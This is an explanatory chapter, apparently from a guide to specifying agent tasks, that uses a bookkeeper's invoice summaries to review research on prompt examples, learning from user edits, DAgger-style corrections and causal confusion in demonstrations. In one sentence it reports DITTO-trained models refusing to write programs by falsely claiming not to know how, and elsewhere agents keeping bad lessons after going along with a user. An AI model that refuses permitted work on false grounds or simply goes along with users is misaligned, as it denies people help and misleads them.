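*Syll* requires the user's confirmation before actions such as purchases, messages to other people and destructive changes. For the first few runs, the bookkeeper could add posting invoices to that list, because neither GPA's confidence score nor UI-Mate's completion criterion tests whether she would have posted a given invoice at all.

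## Putting example outputs in the prompt

Some parts of the invoice job don't need a recording. Suppose the manager wants a short summary of every invoice. The bookkeeper doesn't care what steps the agent takes, as long as its summaries look like hers, so she can put a few of her own in the prompt.

### What each example settles

Without examples, her prompt is the invoice and one instruction: "Summarise this invoice for the manager." A current model will probably get the facts right, but the prompt doesn't show what a summary looks like at this firm, so the model might write a paragraph, a table or an email. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists unfamiliar formats and specialised labelling schemes among the cases where a prompt without examples tends to fail.

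So she adds one of her own:

```
Summarise this invoice for the manager.

EXAMPLE 1
Invoice: Birch Joinery, no. 877, 2 October. Six oak shelves,
  £640. Delivery, £160. Total £800. Due 1 November.
Summary: Birch Joinery, £800, due 1 Nov. Shelves.
```

This settles most of the format. It also shows what to leave out, but only because she included the invoice. The summary alone wouldn't show that she had omitted an invoice number and a delivery charge.

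One example still leaves plenty of questions. If an invoice covers two kinds of goods, does she list both? What happens to the pence? Do any invoices need a comment? She adds two more examples to answer these:

```
EXAMPLE 2
Invoice: Calder & Co, no. 3310, 3 October. Leaflets, £212.40.
  Business cards, £95.20. Total £307.60. Due 2 November.
Summary: Calder & Co, £308, due 2 Nov. Leaflets, business cards.

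EXAMPLE 3
Invoice: Norden Freight, no. NF-2051, 6 October. Haulage, one
  pallet, £640. Total £640. Due 5 November.
Summary: CHECK. Norden Freight, £640, due 5 Nov. Haulage.
```

| | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Open | One line with supplier, total, due date and goods | Also whole pounds, and "CHECK" at the start of some lines |
| Length | Open | Seven words | A little longer if there are more goods |
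| Tone | Open, apart from "for the manager" | Terse, with no greeting | The same |
| Level of detail | Open | No invoice number or breakdown | Every kind of goods, but not delivery |
| Decision boundary | Open | Open, with no sign that there is a decision to make | One invoice gets "CHECK", for an unstated reason |

The small Norden invoice again rules out a large amount or an early due date as the reason for "CHECK", but "any haulage firm" fits as well as "Norden Freight". (Even the rounding is slightly open, because £308 could come from rounding to the nearest pound or always rounding up.)

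One or two examples are usually enough to show the format, but a decision boundary is much harder to show because each example gives only one point on one side of it. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, has a sample prompt that sorts product reviews into positive, negative and neutral, and labels "Battery life is okay, but the ear pads feel cheap" as neutral. That example helps with lukewarm reviews, but it doesn't show how to label a review that contains both glowing praise and a serious complaint. The bookkeeper should keep her three examples for the format and write the rule for "CHECK" in a sentence.

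### What the early research found

*Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) popularised putting examples in the prompt. A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot, and one with a few is called few-shot. With a few examples, GPT-3 could compete with models trained for a single language task, as Dwivedi and Soni recount in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026). *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) also quotes the finding that few-shot performance rose faster with model size than zero-shot performance did.

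Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether models work out a task from the examples in the prompt by replacing the examples' correct answers with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". *When Context Sticks* (2026) reports that this often lowered performance only modestly on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples apparently helped more by showing which answers were allowed and how to format them than by showing which answer went with which input.

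Xie and colleagues, as summarised by Dwivedi and Soni, explain learning from examples as a form of Bayesian updating, with a prior that comes from the model's training. A couple of film reviews are enough for the model to identify a task it already knows, and it can then ignore a few odd labels. The bookkeeper's rule for "CHECK" appears nowhere in the model's training, so the model can learn it only from the labels in her examples.

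Later work showed that models can learn from the labels too. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, swapped the labels consistently instead of scrambling them. Small models mostly stuck to the words' ordinary meanings, while large ones could follow the swapped labels. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports something similar with recent models. In an artificial puzzle, the names of fruit stood for points in a network, and the model had to predict which fruit was two steps to the right. With 32 examples and its reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the examples did more than help the model rule out unlikely answers. A wrong label in an example may therefore influence a current model's answers considerably.

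The order of the examples mattered a great deal in early models. *Order Matters* (2025) summarises two findings. In 2021, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. A year later, Lu and colleagues found that good orders could nearly match the best results of the time, while bad ones came close to random guessing. Position can also affect models that read images. In *SMMILE* (2025), a test that uses medical images, the last examples influenced models the most, a pattern called recency bias.

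*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models within a family were less sensitive to the prompt. Sensitivity also dropped substantially when the prompt included one example instead of none, which is a decent reason to include one even if the instructions already seem clear.

### More examples can make things worse

Dwivedi and Soni gave five small or older models between zero and eight examples and asked them to sort 200 news articles into four categories. Two of the models did best with no examples, two with two examples and one with eight. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.5 out of 100 with no examples, 86.5 with one and 55.3 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B scored 90.7 with no examples and 63.5 with two.

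They conclude that no number of examples suits every model, which is probably right, but their set-up makes the problem look worse than it is. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four categories had no example, and a model might reasonably have taken the missing categories to be unlikely. They also used a fixed set of examples and grouped them by category, so some of the damage may have come from the particular examples or their order.

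Other recent results are just as mixed. In *TransMode-LLM* (2026), which predicts how people will travel, the researchers tried several numbers of examples and compared the best result with using none. Even then, examples usually improved accuracy but not always. In *Absurd World* (2026), a set of puzzles about worlds with altered rules, examples consistently made performance worse, and the researchers weren't sure why. Models that reason before answering scored 100% on these puzzles without examples.

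These results are a good reason to be wary of adding examples to a task that the model can already do. They don't count against showing the model an example of a summary in a house style, because it can't work out that style by reasoning.

### Worked solutions on three small models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, give a clearer picture of what goes wrong. Their main subject is software that writes prompts automatically, but they also tested a simple alternative, which was to put three worked solutions in the prompt. The solutions were successful attempts by a model at other problems, and the researchers chose them at random for each new problem. They tested three small models, each with roughly eight billion weights. These are the scores without and with the solutions:

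| Test | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 87.5 → 68.1 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 83.2 → 79.8 |
| IFBench (following unfamiliar instructions) | 28.5 → 26.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 32.4 → 30.5 |
| AppWorld (an agent working in simulated apps) | 26.4 → 28.5 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 21.6 → 23.1 |

On the mathematics test, the same kind of help lowered Ministral's score by 19 points and raised Gemma's by ten. Scores on the agent test rose by 1.4 to 2.0 points, but they typically varied by two to four points between repeats, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

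In 15.1% of its responses, Ministral gave the answer to one of the examples instead of the new problem, which could account for most of its drop in accuracy. This happened much more often with longer examples. When the researchers used three solutions to harder problems, the prompt grew from about 3,900 tokens to 11,100. Ministral then answered the wrong problem 64.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 26.5%. With one of these long solutions, the prompt was about 3,800 tokens and accuracy recovered to 68.5%.

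The worked solutions probably helped Gemma mainly by showing it where to put its answer. The instructions told the model to put its final answer in a box, and Gemma often didn't. When another model extracted the answers from these failed attempts, Gemma's score without any worked solutions rose from 67.7 to about 91. The benefit of the automatically written prompts almost vanished under the same check, which the researchers didn't run for the worked solutions. Dwivedi and Soni had a similar problem with Llama 3.3 70B, whose score roughly tripled in the worst case once they fixed the program that read its answers.

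Good examples can improve accuracy as well as fix the format. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a reworded version of each mathematics problem and used its solution as the example. This worked much better than using unrelated solutions or none. But when they repeated the same example many times, accuracy first rose and eventually fell below the score with no example. Prompt length alone can therefore cancel the benefit, at least in models this small.

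The bookkeeper's summaries are a few words each, so three of them won't overload any model. Three complete twelve-page contracts with their summaries might.

### Whole runs as examples

An example can also be a whole trajectory from an earlier task. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied which trajectories to use. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and wrote code to control nine simulated apps in AppWorld, for example to request money from a friend or count the user's playlists.

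The researchers first had the agent solve 141 practice tasks and kept the successful trajectories. As it solved more tasks, it could use those solutions as examples for the rest, so nobody had to write demonstrations by hand. They then tested the agent on 168 new tasks, which came in groups of three versions:

| Example in the prompt | Tasks completed | Groups with all three versions completed | Average steps |
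|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One written by a person, the same for every task | 50.6% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One of the agent's own, chosen at random | 58.9% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| The one from the most similar task | 64.0% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two, chosen to complement each other | 65.8% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

Including a random trajectory added almost 24 points, presumably because it showed the agent how to log in, look up a command and finish a task. Choosing a trajectory from a similar task added another five points. The agent's own runs also worked better than the simplified trajectory a person had written.

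For the last row, the software compared the new task with the practice tasks and picked two that together covered the new task's different parts. For a request to find an invoice in an email and pay a friend's share, the agent might get one trajectory about email and another about payments. Choosing each one separately by similarity could yield two about email. With the complementary pair, the agent completed only about three more of the 168 tasks than with the single most similar trajectory, but it was noticeably more consistent across the three versions of a task.

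Each extra trajectory added around 100,000 tokens per task, because the agent resends the whole prompt to the model at every step. Using two trajectories instead of one raised the average cost by 40%. That increase would be hard to justify for three tasks in 168, unless consistency was particularly important.

Snippets are a cheaper option. At each step, the software searches the old trajectories for thoughts similar to the agent's latest written thought and adds up to two snippets to the end of the prompt. Each snippet contains the matching step and the one after it, and the software removes it once the agent has chosen its next action. Snippets generally improved performance at almost no cost, but they didn't help when used with the best pair of trajectories, where the agent completed 65.8% of the tasks with or without them. On a harder set with unfamiliar apps, they lowered its score from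 38.7% to 38.2%.

These gains are far larger than the one or two points that Zhang and colleagues found in AppWorld. Their random choice of examples can't fully explain the difference, since a random trajectory also helped GPT-4o a lot. Their models were much smaller than GPT-4o and may have struggled to use such long examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model that needs less help with the basics would probably gain less. The bookkeeper's best option is probably one successful run of a similar job, with shorter extracts if the agent needs help with a particular step.

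### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

Anthropic has changed its advice on how many examples to include several times. In 2024, it recommended three to five and said more examples would improve performance. Its *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) recommends starting with one and adding more only if the output still isn't right. By June 2026, Anthropic was again suggesting three to five, but the October version of its *Prompting best practices* gives no number.

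OpenAI's developer guide suggests including "a handful" of examples, while an OpenAI help article recommends trying a prompt without any first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* gives no advice on text examples, but it recommends a visual reference for design work because some details are hard to put into words. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* makes a similar point about software, calling existing source code the best reference.

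The companies agree that examples should be varied. Anthropic adds that they should closely match the real task and include unusual cases, so that the model doesn't pick up an accidental pattern. It also warned in 2025 that its newer models are very sensitive to the details of examples, which makes a careless example riskier. For problems that need reasoning, it recommends showing the problem, the method and the expected answer.

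OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice differs most on how to order the parts of a prompt. OpenAI usually places examples after the instructions and before any background material, which goes near the end because it may change with each request. Keeping the unchanging parts first also lets the system reuse earlier processing, which makes requests faster and cheaper. Anthropic recommends putting long documents at the top, above the instructions and examples, when the material exceeds about 20,000 tokens. Neither guide gives test results for its advice on examples, so a user with a lot of material should try both arrangements.

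### Rules for the bookkeeper's prompt

She should start with one typical example and run the prompt on several real invoices. If the summaries come out right, she can stop. Otherwise, each example she adds should fix a particular problem she has seen. For a style or format, three to five examples is a sensible upper limit. If she needs more than that to convey a decision, she probably needs to write down the rule.

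As with the flagged invoices, the examples should vary in whatever doesn't matter but match exactly in everything she wants the agent to copy. If one summary has "1 Nov" and another has "November 2nd", the examples don't show which she prefers. For "CHECK", the near miss from another haulage firm is worth adding too. No example should contradict the written instructions. Summaries she has already corrected and approved are a good source of examples.

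Ministral's mistakes are a good reason to label everything clearly. Each example needs its own heading or pair of tags, with the invoice and summary marked separately. The real invoice needs a different label, such as "INVOICE TO SUMMARISE". She can add a sentence like "Copy the style of the examples, but take every fact from the new invoice." Labelling the reason for an unusual output also helps, as in "CHECK, because the supplier is Norden Freight".

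For short invoices, the instructions should come first, then the examples, then the new invoice. She shouldn't put all the "CHECK" examples at the end, where a model with a recency bias might give them too much weight. She can quickly check for this problem by reversing the examples and running the same five invoices again. If "CHECK" appears on different invoices than before, the agent is relying on the order, and she should make the written rule clearer before adding more examples.

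## Correcting the agent's work as a way to specify it

Once the agent is drafting invoice summaries, the bookkeeper can teach it by correcting the wrong ones. Suppose its current rule gives the right result for 19 invoices in 20. If she writes another summary herself as an example, there is only a 5% chance that it will contradict that rule. A correction always contradicts the rule, because she makes one only when her rule and the agent's give different results. Each correction therefore rules out the candidate rule the agent was using.

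She still has to read about 20 drafts to find the bad one, but reading a one-line summary is quicker than writing it. She may also miss mistakes, so a draft she leaves alone is only weak evidence that the agent got it right.

### One edit, three readings

Elder Print sends an invoice dated 8 October. The terms are 30 days, but the printed due date is 14 November. The agent writes "Elder Print, £620, due 14 Nov. Leaflets." and the bookkeeper changes "14 Nov" to "7 Nov". Here are three possible reasons, with the dates the agent should give on two later invoices:

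| Reading | Why she changed it | Printed date 19 Nov, terms give 19 Nov | Printed date 30 Nov, terms give 20 Nov |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | Elder Print asked for early payment this month | 19 Nov | 30 Nov |
| General preference | She gives the manager a date one week before the printed one | 12 Nov | 23 Nov |
| Repair of an error | The printed date was wrong, and 30 days from 8 October is 7 November | 19 Nov | 20 Nov |

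If it's a general preference, the agent still doesn't know whether it covers every supplier or only Elder Print. It could wait for an invoice like the one in the last column, but asking her would be quicker. An answer such as "just this once", "always" or "you got the date wrong" would be enough to choose a row.

People often don't make it clear that a request should last. *Decision Context* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from corrections, gives the example "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts", a correction that sounds like a casual remark. The memory system in *MindMemOS* (2026) sorts corrections by how long they should last. It doesn't store those that apply only to the current task. If a correction applies only in a particular situation, the system stores it with its conditions, and it keeps the rest as long-term facts or preferences. The categories are sensible,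 but the system still has to guess which one fits when the user gives no reason.

### Inferring a preference from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, turned edits into short written preferences. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When a new document arrives, the software finds the most similar past documents and the preferences it inferred from the user's edits to them.
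2. If it retrieves several preferences, a language model combines them into one.
3. The agent adds this preference to its prompt and writes a draft, which the user edits.
4. If the user changed a lot, a model writes the preference that best explains the edit. If the user changed little or nothing, the software keeps the preference it had just used.
5. The software stores the preference for future documents.

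The researchers tested CIPHER on summaries and emails for 200 rounds each, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user had a different hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages. The agent wasn't told which kind of document it had.

The best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third on summaries and by 73% on emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing. An agent that received the true preference every time reduced it by 86% on summaries and 94% on emails, so CIPHER still had much room to improve on summaries. Two simpler methods that inferred a single preference for all documents led to 20% and 35% more editing on summaries than no learning. Similarly, if the bookkeeper's edits taught her agent to be terse everywhere, her letters to suppliers could get worse.

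The simulated user never made a one-off change or fixed a wrong date, so this experiment left out most of the ambiguity in the Elder Print edit. The newer *LiveAsset* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its simulator compares the agent's work with the task's requirements and writes corrections for those the agent missed. The software then checks that the corrections haven't added any requirements. A busy person's corrections are unlikely to be so complete or consistent.

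### Training a model on edits

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. DITTO briefly trains the model to imitate fewer than ten texts that the user has written or edited, then has the model write its own drafts for the same prompts. It assumes that the user's text is better than any of these drafts, and that later drafts are usually better than earlier ones. It trains the model to make the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, then repeats the process with new drafts. A few texts can therefore supply many comparisons.

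In the main user study, 16 people each provided four emails, often by heavily editing a GPT-4 draft. They then compared emails for two new tasks without knowing which method produced them. DITTO, running on a small model, won 68.8% of its comparisons. Ordinary training on the four emails won 55.5%, GPT-4 with the emails in its prompt won 51.6%, and GPT-4 with a prompt the person had written won 46.9%. One of the researchers chose the better draft in 500 pairs, but training on those choices did worse than DITTO with four of that researcher's emails.

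These results are good evidence that a few edited texts can convey a style better than many simple choices between drafts. But a current model would probably make better use of examples in its prompt than GPT-4 did. DITTO also took about 15 minutes to train. Some of the trained models refused to write programs, replying that they didn't know how. The researchers fixed the refusals by switching off the added weights for other tasks.

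DITTO's assumption that the user's text is good may fail if the user fixes only part of a draft. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, tested this with simulated users. A thorough editor enforced every preference, while a partial editor enforced only some of them each time. The researchers trained one model to imitate the edited texts, another to prefer each edited text to the original draft, and a third to do both. They then measured how much editing the thorough editor still had to do, relative to the length of the draft:

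| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer it to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

On summaries, imitation helped a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. A partly fixed draft still contains faults, and a model that imitates it learns those too. Training the model only to recognize that the edited version is better than the draft avoids this problem, and on emails it worked equally well with both editors. But on summaries with thorough edits, this method was worse than no training.

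The bookkeeper can apply the same distinction without training a model. If she fixes the date in a summary but leaves a clumsy description, she shouldn't paste the result into her prompt as an example of a good summary.

### Stepping in during a task

In a longer job, an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If the agent opens the wrong supplier's account, it sees screens that weren't in the bookkeeper's recording.

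Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed this problem of compounding error. Suppose an agent has learned from an expert's demonstrations and makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert would reach. After one mistake, it may be somewhere unfamiliar and get every remaining step wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as about

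T²ε

If the agent has also learned what to do in the situations it reaches itself, and its error rate there is ε, the expected number of mistakes is only Tε. In a 32-step office task with a 1% error rate, an agent that never recovers from its first mistake gets an average of 4.8 steps wrong, compared with 0.32 for one whose error rate stays at 1%. For a task twice as long, the averages are 17 and 0.64.

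Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of using the agent is then at most uTε. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small, but if the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. For example, the bookkeeper can close an account that the agent opened by mistake, but she may not be able to recover a payment it sent.

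Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), obtains the missing lessons like this:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner attempt the task and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner and repeat.

In a kart-racing game, training on more of the expert's laps didn't help the learner, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the learner stopped falling off the track. In Super Mario Bros., a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data didn't show how to get free.

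DAgger also gives the learner more data, which could explain some of its success. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates this effect from the benefit of labelling situations the learner reaches. With 26,373 labelled actions from the teacher's own runs, the robot succeeded in 66.7% of 511 test scenes. With the same number of labels from situations the learner had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. Even 111,555 labels from the teacher's runs raised success to only 78.8%. This is strong evidence that the situations in which corrections are given matter more than the number of corrections.

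### The same idea with language models

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) adapted DAgger to agents that fix software bugs. A weaker model starts each task, and a stronger one takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns and finishes it. They kept only the successful runs and trained the weaker model on the stronger model's part of each.

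Their larger student model originally solved 31.2% of 500 test problems. Training on 3,000 complete runs by the expert raised this to 36.0%, while 2,000 complete runs and 961 takeovers raised it to 40.0%. When the researchers also trained the student on its own steps from before the takeovers, its score was only 31.8%, so copying the mistakes along with the corrections removed almost all the benefit. (This made no difference to a smaller student.)

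*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original method. At each turn, either the student or the teacher model was chosen at random to act, and the teacher supplied the right action in both cases. The teacher took fewer turns as training went on. The smaller of the two students trained this way solved 27.3% of 466 bug-fixing problems, compared with 22.9% after training on the teacher's own successful runs. For the larger student, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%.

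The teachers in both studies were models, which can answer thousands of questions without tiring. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that people find it hard to give good corrections while control keeps switching back and forth. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take control and when to return it. Judging every step is also difficult in office work, since some actions prove right or wrong only later. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) therefore looks for the first error in a run instead.

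The bookkeeper could similarly let the agent work in her test ledger until it makes its first mistake, then take over and finish the invoice. A new demonstration without the mistake would not show the situation in which the agent needed help. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) proposes that coding agents turn interventions like this into reusable skills. The skill should describe the situation and the recovery, without presenting the agent's mistake as part of the procedure.

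### Changing the skill or only the result

A correction to one summary won't affect the next unless it is somehow retained. Anthropic's recorder can propose changes to an existing skill, but someone has to decide whether the skill is what needs changing.

The right correction depends on what caused the mistake. If the agent misread a blurred date, another rule about dates probably won't help. *Bian Que* (2026) describes agents that help run online services. The system revises the skill when an agent looks up the wrong information or reasons badly from the right information, and corrects the stored information when that is wrong. *SkillEvo* (2026) changes a skill only when the agent lacked knowledge, and leaves it alone when the task was beyond the model or the evaluation was unreliable.

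To decide how far a correction should reach, the bookkeeper can name another invoice on which she would make the same change, and a similar one on which she wouldn't. If no other invoice comes to mind, she should change only this summary. If the printed date on Elder Print's invoice was wrong, she can name any invoice whose terms and due date disagree, and exclude those where they match. The skill might then gain this entry:

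```
DUE DATE
- Work out the due date from the invoice date and the terms.
  If the printed date is different, use the date from the
  terms and tell the user.
  Reason: Elder Print, October. The invoice said 14 Nov,
  but its 30-day terms gave 7 Nov.
```

The last two lines record why the rule exists. *After the Fix* (2026) points out that a skill makes a rule easier to find but can leave out the context that shows where it applies. It recommends keeping useful corrections but not making every accepted decision a default.

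The bookkeeper should then check that the new entry hasn't broken anything. SkillOpt, a method described in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), makes small edits to a skill, tries the old and new versions on the same cases, and saves the new version only if it has a higher average score. She could do this with ten summaries she has already approved, but she should look at each result, because the average can improve even when a summary that used to be right is now wrong. In *EvoAgent* (2026), the user also confirms every change to a skill.

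Agents may not consistently apply even a good lesson. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested agents that wrote lessons from their own mistakes. On 185 tasks the agents had previously failed, the lessons raised the share they solved in all three later attempts from 9.7% to 18.9%. They still failed at least once on about four in five of these tasks. *TellOnce* (2026) points out that remembering a correction doesn't guarantee acting on it, and adds an automatic check where a reliable one is possible. A short script could check the due dates, but checking whether a summary sounds right would be much harder.

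### When corrections disagree

As corrections accumulate, some will conflict. In March the bookkeeper might ask for suppliers' full names, and in June for short names for regular suppliers. The manager might ask for account codes instead. *Decision Context* notes that when someone corrects the same behaviour repeatedly, only the final version matters, but its conditions must be kept. The June correction should therefore replace the March rule only for regular suppliers. The order of the requests can't settle the disagreement between the bookkeeper and the manager, so the skill should state whose preference applies to which document.

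Adding the new rule beneath the old one is risky, even if the new one is dated later. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents use remembered information, found that an outdated preference could still influence an answer even when the agent recognised the newer one. Agents also applied one person's valid preference to other people or to shared decisions.

Telling the agent to forget something may not be enough. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had saved bad lessons after going along with a user. On later tasks in the same area, one agent failed 36.3% of the time. Retracting the lesson in conversation reduced this only to 33.6%, while editing the saved memory reduced it to 30.3%. A second agent showed a similar pattern. When the bookkeeper changes her mind, she should open the skill, delete the old rule and check that no other line repeats it.

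## How demonstrations mislead agents

Deleting a bad rule helps only if the agent doesn't learn it again. If the rule came from something misleading in the demonstration, the agent may draw the same conclusion the next time it reads the recording. The right fix depends on what misled the agent.

### An accidental detail becomes the rule

In the bookkeeper's first recording, the three Norden invoices were also the largest and the most urgent, so the agent had to choose between rules that fitted the recording equally well. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measured which rule a model picks in such cases.

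Researchers gave 16 labelled texts to two versions of GPT-3. In one test, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for the opinion or the subject. The models then labelled 1,200 texts for which the two readings gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions generally labelled by opinion, and they also relied on opinion more than on features such as the review's length or final punctuation mark.

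That preference is helpful if the user wants to sort reviews by opinion. Si and colleagues therefore tried to steer the models towards the less obvious feature. These are the average results for the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions:

| What the researchers changed in the prompt | Answers that followed the intended feature |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5% |
| Half the examples now fitted only the intended feature | 51.6% |
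| An instruction named the feature | 54.7% |
| The labels had meanings, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
| Each example came with a reason for its label | 64.3% |

Even with a direct instruction, the model scored only about 50% on average, which is what a model with no preference would score. Results also varied widely depending on the intended feature. Meaningful labels raised the score from 28.7% to 95.5% when the feature was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction. An instruction slightly lowered the score when the feature was whether two sentences shared the same words.

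A current model would probably follow a plain instruction much more reliably. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) tested models with rules and examples that contradicted each other. On mathematical tasks, the models tended to follow the formal rule, while the influence of the examples varied with the model and the task. These preferences changed in software and clinical tasks, so a written rule is good protection against misleading examples but not a guarantee.

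An agent can also learn the right rule and still keep a wrong one. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), agents had to work out which keys open which boxes after seeing misleading evidence. GPT-5.2 found the true rule, to match the numbers, but kept matching colours for any key without a number. This did no harm in the test. An agent that did the same with the bookkeeper's invoices might learn about Norden and still flag large invoices from suppliers it had never seen.

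An agent misled by a demonstration makes mistakes that share a feature, such as unwanted flags on everything over £2,500. Running the agent several times on the same invoice may not reveal the problem. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports on models that wrote ten programs from an incomplete description of a small programming problem. All ten programs did the same thing on 50.3% to 73.0% of the problems in one set, depending on the model. Agreement between runs shows that the model interprets the task consistently, but that interpretation may not be what the user intended.

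Asking the agent to check its own rule has a similar weakness. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) found that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's current guess, strongly predicted failure in rule-discovery games. The bookkeeper should ask the agent for an invoice that could prove its rule wrong, then say what she would do with it.

### A consequence looks like a cause

The demonstrator's own actions create some misleading clues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Suppose two identical networks learn to drive by predicting what a human driver did in each recorded image. One sees only the road, while the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

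In recordings of a human driving, the car's brake light is a nearly perfect sign that the driver is braking, and it is much easier to spot than a pedestrian. A network that can see the light learns to brake when it is on. This network predicts the human's actions very well, but on the road the light won't come on until the network brakes, so it drives straight at the pedestrian. Mistaking something that merely accompanies an action for its cause is called causal confusion. A second network, trained with the light hidden, drives better even though it has less information.

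Giving an agent more information can help it predict recorded actions but make it perform worse when it acts. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduced this effect in Atari games by printing the player's previous move as a number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, a network that could see this number predicted the recorded moves better than one that couldn't, but scored fewer points when it played. The paper also cites an experiment in a realistic driving game, in which some networks received the car's recent path as well as the current view. Those networks predicted the recorded driving better than networks given only the current view, but when they drove, they covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

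An agent trained on recordings of a person can learn to repeat the previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. This rule predicts most of a recording because people usually continue what they were just doing. It fails when the person changes course, and those moments are often the ones that matter.

To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues treated each feature as something that either matters or doesn't. With n features there are

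2ⁿ

possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten features. They trained one network that could act on any of these sets while ignoring the other features. Then they either let it play and favoured the sets that scored well, or asked the expert what to do in the situations where the sets disagreed most. The second method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, because each answer only had to separate a limited number of explanations.

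A demonstrator can often get a similar benefit by varying the starting conditions. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup that is always next to a bowl. The robot may be finding the bowl rather than the cup, and moving the bowl between demonstrations would reveal this. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses varied starting states to identify confusing observations and hide them from the learner. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human looked to guide the learner's attention.

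More data of the same kind may not prevent causal confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robots that learned goals from people's choices between pairs of attempts and were prone to this confusion even after large numbers of choices.

An agent can mistake the result of an action for the reason to take it. Suppose a bookkeeper demonstrates how to flag invoices, and flagging an invoice changes its status to "awaiting approval". If the recorder takes its screenshot slightly late, every flagged invoice already has that status, so the rule "flag the invoices that are awaiting approval" fits the recording perfectly. The next week, no new invoice has that status, so the agent flags nothing. A language model would probably recognise "awaiting approval" as a result of flagging, but it might not recognise a status code such as "ST4". An agent with this problem typically matches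 the recording perfectly but fails on live work. If it improves when part of the screen is hidden, this explanation is more likely.

### The new case looks too much like the old one

A demonstration can also mislead an agent by resembling the new task too closely. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test in which copying an example and following the rule give different answers. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". An example shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um". The correct answer for "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

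Of 17 mostly small open models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight strongly favoured the correct one and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference, since the 12-billion-weight Pythia copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rule. Yang and colleagues also tested one model at different points in its training. It copied at first, and learned to combine the endings only long after it could handle each one separately.

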